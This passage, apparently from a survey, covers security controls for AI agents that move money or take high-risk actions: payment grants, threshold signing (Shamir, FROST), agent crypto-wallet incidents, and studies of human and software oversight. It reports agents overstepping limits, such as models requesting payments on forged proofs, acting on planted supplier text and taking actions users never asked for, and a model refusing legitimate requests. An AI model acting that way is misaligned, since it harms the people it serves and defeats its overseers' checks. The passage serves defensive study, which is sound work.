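AP2 fits shopping better than treasury work. In AP2, a merchant signs the checkout, whereas most suppliers send an invoice. The documentation lists card payments as the initial focus and bank transfers as a later addition. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of agent-payment security, found no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. AP2's signed records could help settle a dispute over what the user approved, but the protocol leaves the rules for disputes to others.

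### A single-use grant for one transfer

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example closer to treasury work, in which a request allows a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC from a company's account to one approved recipient, Alice. Software turns the request into one exact transfer of 7,500 USDC and also fixes the network and a maximum fee of 25 units.

The transfer then has to satisfy two policies. The root policy caps the amount at 10,000 and requires an approved recipient and a sufficient balance. The operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires approval by a quorum. The operational policy can add conditions but can't remove any from the root policy, so a manager who edits it can't accidentally drop the recipient check. Every piece of evidence must refer to this exact transfer, and the transfer is refused if any evidence is missing, expired or contradictory.

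If the transfer passes the checks, the software issues a single-use grant, much like Santos-Grueiro's reservation. At the commit point, the software repeats the checks and uses up the grant as it makes the transfer. If someone changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, the grant no longer matches the transfer. A change to either policy also invalidates the grant.

Wu and colleagues built a small version of the system in Python. It gave the expected result in all 34 tests of its decisions and all 15 tests of what happens to a grant afterwards. They also ran 100 trials with 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, a request to revoke a grant ran at the same time as a request to use it, and no transfer followed a revocation. These results are useful for payments, where a program may send the same request repeatedly. But the tests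 moved no real money, and the program that made the decisions shared some code with the one that checked them, so both could have the same fault.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not establish that the original request reflected what a person wanted, that the evidence was true, that the payment system carried out the approved transfer faithfully, or that the agent had no other route to the money. A company has to ensure those things itself.

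The example also has no running total, so forty grants of $8,900 would all pass and move $356,000 if the account held enough money and the approvers agreed each time. The balance check ties each grant to a particular version of the account's records, so any other payment from the account invalidates the grant. This prevents two grants from spending the same money, but a busy treasury account might change so often that legitimate transfers would need repeated checks.

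### Losses from agents' own transfers

There is little public evidence of losses from transfers by agents. Most of it comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone can see that a transfer happened but not why. In March 2025 an attacker took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from a wallet run by aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. The operator said the attacker had broken into the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions to send the money. The transfer can be verified on the blockchain, but the explanation comes from the operator alone. If that account is right, the case resembles the misuse of Adobe's build server more than prompt injection.

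In February 2026, a stranger on social media asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for a small sum, and the agent sent them tokens that press reports valued at $250,000 or more. This appears to have been the agent's own error. The figure probably overstates the loss, because a large sale would push down the price of such a thinly traded token.

Neither case involved a company's bank account. Companies rarely disclose payment mistakes, and a mistaken transfer looks the same on a bank statement whether a clerk or a model prepared it. The lack of reported cases therefore doesn't show that losses are rare. The attack described earlier, in which a planted invoice led a finance agent to pay an outsider, was a worked example, not a real incident.

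Mao and colleagues list twelve ways in which a fault in one part of an agent payment system could cause harm in another, and they mark three as more speculative because there is less direct evidence for them. They also repeat an estimate that agents on the Virtuals platform have paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or any check on delivery. Nobody has audited this figure, which measures money at risk rather than losses.

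### Does approval defeat the purpose?

People who build automated payment systems object that waiting for a person destroys the systems' value, and for some payments they are right. An agent that buys market data at two cents a query may make a thousand purchases a day, and one minute of a reviewer's time would cost more than many queries combined. A daily budget is a better control here because it allows all thousand purchases and caps the loss at $20 a day.

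The objection is much weaker for supplier invoices, which often allow 30 days for payment. A company might make 600 such payments a month, of which 570 go to approved accounts and are under $5,000. Software can release those automatically, up to a daily limit. A person reviews the other 30, which have new bank details, unusually large amounts or some other irregularity. With only one or two of these each working day, the reviewer has time to phone each supplier. Mao and colleagues call this supervised autonomy, in which the agent makes approved kinds of payment within strict limits and people decide the exceptions.

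Payment protocols can also send some of an agent's purchases to a person for approval. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the verifying company to treat any condition it does not recognise as a failure. The company can then return an error that sends the purchase back to the user for direct approval. This delays the purchase, but the agent can carry on with others.

Large, urgent payments are harder to handle. A clearing house, which guarantees trades between financial firms, may demand millions in extra collateral within an hour. But the company knows the clearing house's account in advance, so it can approve that account with a separate, high limit. If the agent sends too much, the clearing house will probably return the excess. A large, urgent payment to a new account should still wait for a call-back, because fraudsters request such payments.

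## Threshold signing: how a key is split and used without being reassembled

Threshold custody, which companies often use for large blockchain balances, lets the holders of key shares sign together without reassembling the key. It also works for signing certificates and software releases. It can stop an agent from signing on its own, but the other holders may still sign without reading the request.

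### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number into *n* shares so that any *t* of them are enough to recover it and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. In the 2-of-3 version, a dealer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each of three holders a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but one point does not.

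Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks a slope of 5. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The line is f(x) = 7 + 5x, and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves 5

Two holders recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 17. When holder *i* works with holder *j*, the weight for *i* is j / (j − i), so the weights for holders 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. Holder 1's weight is 3 × 9 = 27, or 10 modulo 17, and holder 3's is −9, or 8 modulo 17. The weighted sum is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which gives the secret, 7, modulo 17.

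The weights depend only on which holders take part. Holders 1 and 2 would use weights 2 and 16, and 2 × 12 + 16 × 0 = 24, which also leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. A secret of 3 would fit a slope of 9, and a secret of 4 would fit a slope of 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. Holder 1 therefore knows no more about the secret than an outsider does, and no amount of computing power changes that. Real systems use a prime about 76 digits long instead of 17, and quorums of more than two holders use curves instead of lines. A 3-of-5 arrangement, for example, uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one.

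Splitting a key into shares is enough for a backup, but not for a key used to sign every day. To sign, the holders would have to bring their shares together on one computer, which would then briefly hold the whole key. Malware on that computer could copy the key and then sign without the holders. The dealer's computer poses the same risk while it creates the shares.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

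Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder draws its own random line and sends every other holder a point on it. Each holder then adds the points it received to its point on its own line. The table shows one way three holders could arrive at the shares in the example.

| | Line | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + 3x | 5 | 8 | 11 |
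| Holder 2 | 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Holder 3 | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 7 + 5x | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The key is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, but no computer ever calculates that sum. The key is unpredictable if at least one honest holder picks a truly random number and nobody can choose their number after seeing the others'.

A dishonest holder could send points that do not lie on one line, which would leave the others with useless shares. To prevent this, each holder disguises its line's two numbers by multiplying each by a fixed point on an elliptic curve, then publishes the results. This multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer. The other holders can use the published values to check their points without learning the line. Adding up the disguised secrets also gives the public key, although nobody knows the matching secret key.

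*Pikachu* (2022), a design for protecting blockchains, signs with a protocol called FROST. It does not use the key generation method first published with FROST, because that method could not identify a misbehaving participant. The group needs to know who misbehaved to exclude them and start again.

### FROST, step by step

Shares work well with Schnorr signatures because the signature formula only adds secrets together and multiplies them by public numbers. The signer has a secret key *s*, and the public key is *s* times the fixed point. For each signature, the signer picks a random number *r*, called a nonce, and calculates *R*, which is *r* times the fixed point. The signer then hashes *R*, the public key and the message to get a number *c*, called the challenge. The signature consists of *R* and *z*, where z = r + c × s. To check it, a verifier multiplies the fixed point by *z* and confirms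 that the result equals *R* plus *c* times the public key.

FROST produces such a signature from shares. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify the protocol in *RFC 9591*, a published internet specification. A coordinator, which needs no secrets, passes messages between the signers in two rounds.

1. In round one, each signer picks two nonces, *d* and *e*. It multiplies both by the fixed point and sends the results, called commitments, to the coordinator.
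2. In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer checks that its own commitments are on the list and that the message is acceptable. It hashes the public key, the message, the commitments and its own number to get a binding factor *b*. It also works out the joint *R* and the challenge *c*.
4. Each signer calculates a partial signature, d + b × e + c × (weight × share), sends it to the coordinator and deletes its nonces.
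5. The coordinator adds the partial signatures and checks the total against the public key.

A small example, with arithmetic modulo 17, shows how the partial signatures combine. Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign and the challenge is 2. Holder 1 has nonces 1 and 6, a binding factor of 3, and a share of 12 weighted by 10. Its partial signature is 1 + 3 × 6 + 2 × (10 × 12) = 259, which reduces to 4. Holder 3 has nonces 11 and 2, a binding factor of 5, and a share of 5 weighted by 8. Its partial signature is 11 + 5 × 2 + 2 × (8 × 5) = 101, which reduces to 16. The two partial signatures add up to 20, so the final signature value is 3.

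A single signer with the whole key would get the same answer. The combined nonce is (1 + 18) + (11 + 10) = 40, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17, and 6 + 2 × 7 = 20 leaves a remainder of 3. The weighted shares add up to the key within the signers' sum, but the nonces hide it. Software that accepts Ed25519, a common type of Schnorr signature, can accept a FROST signature without change.

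The binding factor ties each partial signature to one message and one list of commitments, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier protocols of this kind. The nonces must be random and used only once. If a signer reuses them for several messages, the partial signatures form a set of equations that others can solve for the signer's share.

An attacker who controls the coordinator and *t* − 1 of the holders can block a FROST signature but cannot forge one. Any chosen signer can also make a signing run fail by sending a bad partial signature or by not replying. The coordinator can trace a bad partial signature to its sender and try again with someone else. A separate protocol, ROAST, runs on top of FROST and keeps going despite such failures.

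Every signer receives the complete message and can refuse to sign it. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate messages so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Like the hardware keystore in Sambrook and Sovio's experiment, a holder's machine that skips validation adds protection against theft of the key but not against its misuse.

### Counted signatures and threshold ECDSA

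An organisation can also give each approver a separate, complete key and have the receiving system count the valid signatures, an approach usually called multi-signature or multisig. Safe, a widely used kind of Ethereum account, works this way. Its counting code runs on the blockchain, so no single company's server can skip the count.

Many systems accept only one signature per action, and often it has to use ECDSA, an older scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. ECDSA's formula multiplies the secret key by the inverse of a secret nonce, so the holders can't just add their partial results. They need extra steps to multiply secrets that none of them knows. *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023), a design for vehicle certificates, uses Schnorr signatures to avoid these steps.

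| | Counted signatures | FROST | Threshold ECDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiving system sees | Each approver's signature | One ordinary Schnorr signature | One ordinary ECDSA signature |
| Evidence of who approved | In the signatures | Only in the holders' own records | Only in the holders' own records |
| Typical failures | Faulty counting code, or an administrator's route around it | Reused nonces, or a signer who drops out | Errors in a more complex protocol, or a signer who drops out |
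| Changing members | Edit the receiving system's list of keys | Issue new shares and keep the public key | Issue new shares and keep the public key |

The added complexity of threshold ECDSA can lead to security weaknesses. *Revisiting DKLs Threshold ECDSA* (Asharov, 2026) examined a protocol that many companies use and found that one component's original settings did not reach the intended level of security and needed adjusting.

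Counted signatures are better for accountability because they show who approved a bad transfer, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part. Some organisations prefer threshold signatures for this reason, since outsiders can't tell from the signature whom they would need to bribe or threaten.

Changing the members of a threshold group is harder than the last row of the table suggests. To replace the shares in the example, the holders can add a random line that passes through zero, such as 3x. The shares 12, 0 and 5 become 15, 6 and 14, and the key is still 7. A thief who copied holder 1's old share and later copies holder 3's new one gets 10 × 12 + 8 × 14 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 11, not the key. But the old shares 12 and 5 still combine to give 7, so a former employee who kept one old share needs only one more from the same period to recover the key.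 If enough members have left that their old shares could form a quorum, the organisation should create a new key and, on a blockchain, move the money to it.

### The chance that an attacker gains a quorum

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder over a year, and that success against one does not affect the others. Under a 2-of-3 arrangement the attacker needs exactly two holders, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

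3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

For 3-of-5, the attacker needs three, four or five holders:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.1%

The table also gives each holder a 5% chance of being unreachable when the organisation needs a signature.

| Arrangement | Attacker gains a quorum | Organisation cannot form one |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
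| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Adding holders without raising the quorum makes theft easier, as the 2-of-5 row shows. Permanent loss of shares is a separate risk that falls under key destruction.

Replacing the shares regularly helps against a thief who copies a share and leaves. If the holders replace their shares every month, the thief has to steal two within the same month. Assuming each share's 5% yearly risk of theft is spread evenly over the year, this lowers the yearly risk for a 2-of-3 key from 0.7% to about 0.07%. Replacement does not stop an intruder who stays on the machine and copies the new share too.

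The weakest assumption here is that holders are compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that compromises every holder at once, such as a flaw in software they all run. The risk becomes about 1.7% for 2-of-3 and 1.1% for 3-of-5, so two more holders bring little benefit. Three departments of a bank are not independent holders if the same administrator can log in to all their signing machines. Human holders can also make the same mistake without any intruder, for example by relying on the same misleading summary.

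In *RSS*, Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026) try to protect the software around each share by running it in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. This should make each holder harder to compromise. But if every holder uses processors from the same maker, a flaw in those processors would expose all the shares together. Using different hardware, administrators and cloud providers would probably make the holders more independent than adding more identical machines would.

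### What an agent should hold

The safest arrangement gives the agent no share of the key. The agent prepares a transfer and sends it to the people who hold shares, who check it and sign or refuse. Text planted in the agent's input can change what it proposes, but the agent cannot help sign the transfer.

Some designs give the agent one share so that the company running the signing service cannot move money without it. The agent's share should count as already compromised, since anyone who can plant text in the agent's inbox may be able to direct it. Under 2-of-3, an attacker who controls the agent needs to compromise only one of the other two holders, which raises the risk of an unauthorized signature from 0.7% to 9.75%. Raising the quorum by one, to 3-of-4 with the agent holding the fourth share, brings the risk back to 0.7%.

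*Guardian* describes a 2-of-3 wallet for AI agents in which each pair of holders has different authority. One pair is for normal operation, one for manual overrides and one for emergencies. One holder, the governor, is a program that takes part only after a transfer passes its policy checks. Signing took a median of 1.1 seconds with everything on one machine, and the policy checks took less than 2 milliseconds.

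The cryptography does not enforce this division of authority. Any two of the three shares produce the same kind of signature on any transfer, and the signature does not show Ethereum which pair signed. The limits hold only as long as each holder refuses requests outside its role. A pair without the governor bypasses the governor's checks, so emergency signing should require at least one person who would notice an unusual request.

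Agents may also have to deal with a holder who refuses to cooperate. IPTF warns that a custody company can freeze a customer's assets by declining to co-sign. It recommends an independent way to withdraw them, such as a transfer signed in advance that becomes valid after a delay. The agent should not have access to that transfer, because it is already fully signed.

### Which proofs exist and what models propose

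A quorum can block an agent's action, but it does not make the agent behave better. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two effects in simulated office tasks. In a typical task, an agent reads a message that a $100 expense claim has been approved, but the company's records show that it has not. The agent can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing. The payment tool pays only if it receives a proof, which is a set of signed statements about that exact claim from enough designated signers.

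Zhu and colleagues define an action's authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to build a valid proof of a false claim. This number is one for a single signer and two for a 2-of-3 rule. The definition assumes that the signers control their credentials independently and that honest signers do not endorse unsupported claims.

Splitting the key limits which proofs can exist, but models often requested the action anyway. In a test with invalid proofs, the payment tool rejected every request.

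| Model | Asked for the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The requests are more interesting than the zeros, which follow from the tool's design. In another test, Nemotron proposed the action in 40% to 50% of trials under several signing rules, even though too few signers were compromised for a valid false proof to exist. Raising the quorum from two to three would make a false proof harder to build, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the model from proposing the action.

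When enough signers were compromised, the false claim passed. Zhu and colleagues showed this with only one model, Llama, which they chose partly because it had behaved as expected in a pilot. The test therefore checks the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often agents would act on such proofs. It still confirms that a valid proof shows only that enough signers endorsed a claim, not that the claim is true.

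Strict rules may also make some models too cautious. With the 2-of-3 rule, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of the trials where the claim was true. An organisation that adds a quorum should therefore measure how much legitimate work stops as well as how many bad requests the tool refuses.

### Why the receiving system must check

A language model cannot check a proof, because it receives only a text description, from which it cannot determine whether a signature is mathematically valid. It may detect an old date, and three of the four models in Zhu and colleagues' study requested the action much less often when a proof was visibly out of date.

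*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) compared telling a model that high-risk actions need a valid token with enforcing that rule in software outside the model. When shown a forged record, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden action in at least 99.4% of trials despite the instruction, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The external software rejected every attempt that lacked a token. It still allowed 97.5% to 98.2% of authorised deletions for the three models that attempted them.

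Before acting on a claim that three directors have signed, a service must check the signatures against public keys it already holds. The check must also cover anything that could make an old approval harmful. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, the holders sign a hash of the mission, the action, the robot's current state, an expiry time and a counter. An attacker who replays an old signature fails because the state or counter no longer matches or the expiry time has passed.

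Software that counts signatures needs to check that each one is valid and comes from a different key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a rule that required two signatures. In 1,000 attempts, an attacker with one real key added a forged signature, and in another 1,000 the attacker submitted the same key twice. The software rejected all 2,000. The duplicate attempts would have succeeded if the software had counted signatures without checking that they came from different keys.

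Checking signatures cannot fix a message that was wrong before anyone signed it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) studied agents that pass signed lists of requirements to one another. When attackers planted text before the signing step, every violation in the trials with signed lists came from a list that was corrupt before it was signed. Extra checks before signing stopped all the unsafe actions in three families of models, but they also blocked between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests. These results are a best case because the checks looked for wording taken from the attacks. Key holders who rely on an agent's summary of an invoice when they sign have the same problem, so they should read the invoice and the exact payment order instead.

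### Quantum computers and the dual gate

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a secret key from the public key alone, without any shares, for both Schnorr signatures and ECDSA. NIST has standardised replacements, and a US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The new schemes are much harder to use with a key split among holders.

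SLH-DSA builds signatures out of hashes. FROST works because the holders can multiply their shares separately and add the results. Hashing does not preserve sums, so the hashes of two shares reveal nothing about the hash of their sum. Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas showed that, for the hash-based schemes in use, any joint signing protocol fails if it uses the hash function without relying on its internal workings. The holders have to compute the hash together on data split among them, which is very slow. Kondi and colleagues regard this as a strong argument against using SLH-DSA where an organisation might need threshold signing.

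*Turning Hash-Based Signatures into Distributed Signatures and Threshold Signatures* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang) describes a faster method for some related schemes. But a trusted dealer has to create the key, which brings back the risk that distributed key generation removes. Each public key also needs a reference file of up to a few gigabytes.

Threshold signing has better prospects with ML-DSA, a signature standard based on mathematical structures called lattices. Researchers presented two threshold versions at USENIX Security in 2026, and other lattice designs such as *LaTSEC* (2026) have followed. None has the years of commercial use that threshold ECDSA has.

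Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, compared six families of design on three properties. An existing system should accept the result as one ordinary signature. No person or machine should be able to sign alone. The organisation should be able to adopt a new signature scheme without rebuilding its quorum. No family had all three:

- Threshold signatures tie the quorum to one scheme, so a change means new shares and a new protocol.
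- Counted signatures are easy to change, but the receiving system needs code that counts them.
- An HSM that signs after checking a quorum's approvals works with existing systems and is easy to change, but it contains the whole key.

Porechna presents this as a pattern in current designs and does not claim to have proved that a design with all three is impossible.

In July 2026, Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, proposed a design that avoids splitting the signing key. The receiving system has two gates, and a request must pass both. For the first gate, each approver signs the request with an ordinary key of any type. The second gate requires shares of a separate secret:

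1. The members use distributed key generation to create a batch of single-use slots. Each slot has two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, which nobody knows, and every member has a share of both. The receiving system gets a hash of each member's shares, mixed with random data.
2. To approve a request, members hash it together with the slot's number to get a value *x*. Each calculates k₁ × x + k₂ from its own shares, reveals those shares and signs the result.
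3. The receiving system checks the signatures and compares the revealed shares with the stored hashes. It combines the results from at least *t* members into a seal for the request and marks the slot as used.

An organisation can move one member at a time to a post-quantum signature without changing the slots. During the move, a quorum is only as strong as its weakest signature. Members can also keep their signing keys in standard HSMs. A threshold protocol needs partial signatures, which most standard HSMs cannot calculate.

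The second gate also protects against a thief who steals *t* signing keys but no slot shares. Most of that benefit seems to come from keeping a second secret in a different place, so it disappears if members store their signing key and slot share on the same laptop. If a request fails after some members have revealed their slot shares, a thief who has the signing keys of *t* of those members can reuse their shares for a different request until the slot is used or cancelled.

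Storage is modest. For 20 members and 10,000 slots, each member sends about 12 megabytes during setup. However, the published program is only a demonstration, and it uses an older kind of signature that a quantum computer could break. Porechna also leaves open which existing setup protocol meets all of the design's requirements. For a company that needs a post-quantum quorum soon and controls the receiving system, counted signatures are simpler and probably good enough.

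### Signing, decryption and everything else

Threshold custody directly controls only actions that need the key. Blockchain transfers are the clearest case. Others include issuing a certificate and signing a software package that customers' devices check before installing.

Holders can also use their shares to decrypt a file without reassembling the split key. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted file's key, and the combined results unlock the file. An agent that needs one file from a sensitive archive can ask the holders to unlock only that file. The holders cannot take back what they have unlocked, so the request should specify the file and who will receive it.

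Deployment and deletion normally need no key. An organisation can add a gate that requires a threshold signature for these actions, but an administrator who can log in directly to the server or storage service can still bypass it. Bank transfers have the same weakness if the company's payment software has a complete bank login.

For software deployment, the organisation can have production machines refuse any software without the quorum's signature, so that an agent cannot install unsigned software just by bypassing the release service. However, the signatures on old versions remain valid, so an agent could still reinstall one with a known security hole. To prevent this, the machines need a list of permitted versions or a minimum version number that the agent cannot change.

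When a company controls the system that checks approvals, requiring several separate signatures is usually better than using a threshold signature. Threshold signatures are worth their complexity mainly when the receiving system accepts only one signature, as a blockchain account or a customer's phone often does. A company's own deletion service can check three signatures as easily as one, and can then log who agreed.

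*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet specification, describes a gate that requires several people to approve an action. Each approver signs a hash of the exact action on their own device. The service that will carry out the action checks that every signature is valid and refers to the same action, that the approvers are on the list for that action, and that they are different people with different keys. By default, all of them must sign within 15 minutes. The service must get the approval policy from its own trusted source, because an attacker could otherwise attach a policy that requires only one approver. It must also run every check itself, even if other software has already done so.

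Schrock warns against describing threshold custody as human approval. Combining shares proves only that enough shares were used, and two of the three holders may be programs that sign whatever arrives. If a company wants evidence that two people agreed to delete a customer database, each must approve that deletion separately, and the storage service must verify both approvals before erasing anything.

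## What human approvers catch, and how several can miss the same thing

Requiring several people to approve an action helps only if at least one of them notices when something is wrong. In experiments published in 2026, people overseeing AI agents missed between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the problems researchers had planted. Approvers who all read the same false description can all make the same mistake, which is how thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit.

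### Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts.

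Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that checks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue, where people stop reading prompts after seeing many harmless ones.

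Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster to begin with.

Users treat plans differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas permission prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of something else. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it is not a detection rate, because some of the rejected plans were probably safe ones that the user didn't like.

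By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had already used the mode that skips the prompts or had told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as an alternative in March, and in August the classifier became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the agent then looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

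The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. However, in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review for work that touches other teams. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Anthropic data that show a similar pattern among experienced users, who approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

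### Missing a problem with time to look

Approving too quickly is only one reason people miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, and participants had no time limit.

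Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't rely on approvers to feel unsure and ask for help. Time on task was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true rate could be much higher than 9%.

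Approvers without technical training may also not know which actions their request covers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 such extra actions (40.3%) and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

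Their approvals varied with the action. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes, since a person may be glad of a phone call they didn't ask for. It is more worrying that 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan also let people set their own rules in advance. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until they were busy. When later asked, they approved 133 of 199 extra actions (66.8%), a much higher rate than people without rules. This may be partly because those who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, so the people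 who did see them were more willing to approve anyway. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group with rules also blocked fewer extra actions overall, even counting the automatic refusals.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use agents that an attacker had already compromised for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and booking travel. The share who noticed anything odd was 8.6% with an ordinary notice at the start, 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Fewer could say what was wrong, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. Li and colleagues report group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the low overall rate is more reliable than the differences between warnings.

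Alerts helped most when checking was easy. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with a faked citation, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel booking with an inflated price, where checking meant looking up fares elsewhere. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users under all three kinds of warning. Some participants who missed the attack took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more.

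Human oversight still has some value. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used manipulative websites themselves with people who oversaw an agent using the sites for them. According to a later summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers a reason for the effort. An approver has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and current interfaces are not designed to help with that.

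### Permitted steps in a forbidden task

Sometimes the approval prompt leaves out a fact the approver needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list, the tool is allowed, and the file name looks ordinary. Approvers can tell that the request is bad only if they know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

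*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per display, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
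| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The last display quoted the user's original restriction and described in one sentence what the pending action would do, such as send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. It linked that sentence to the events behind it and left the reviewer to decide whether the action was allowed.

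Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging them better may have helped too, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points between the last two displays is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either of those displays. Reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the displays grew more detailed. In an office where bad requests are rare, those extra refusals would add up to much more than in the study.

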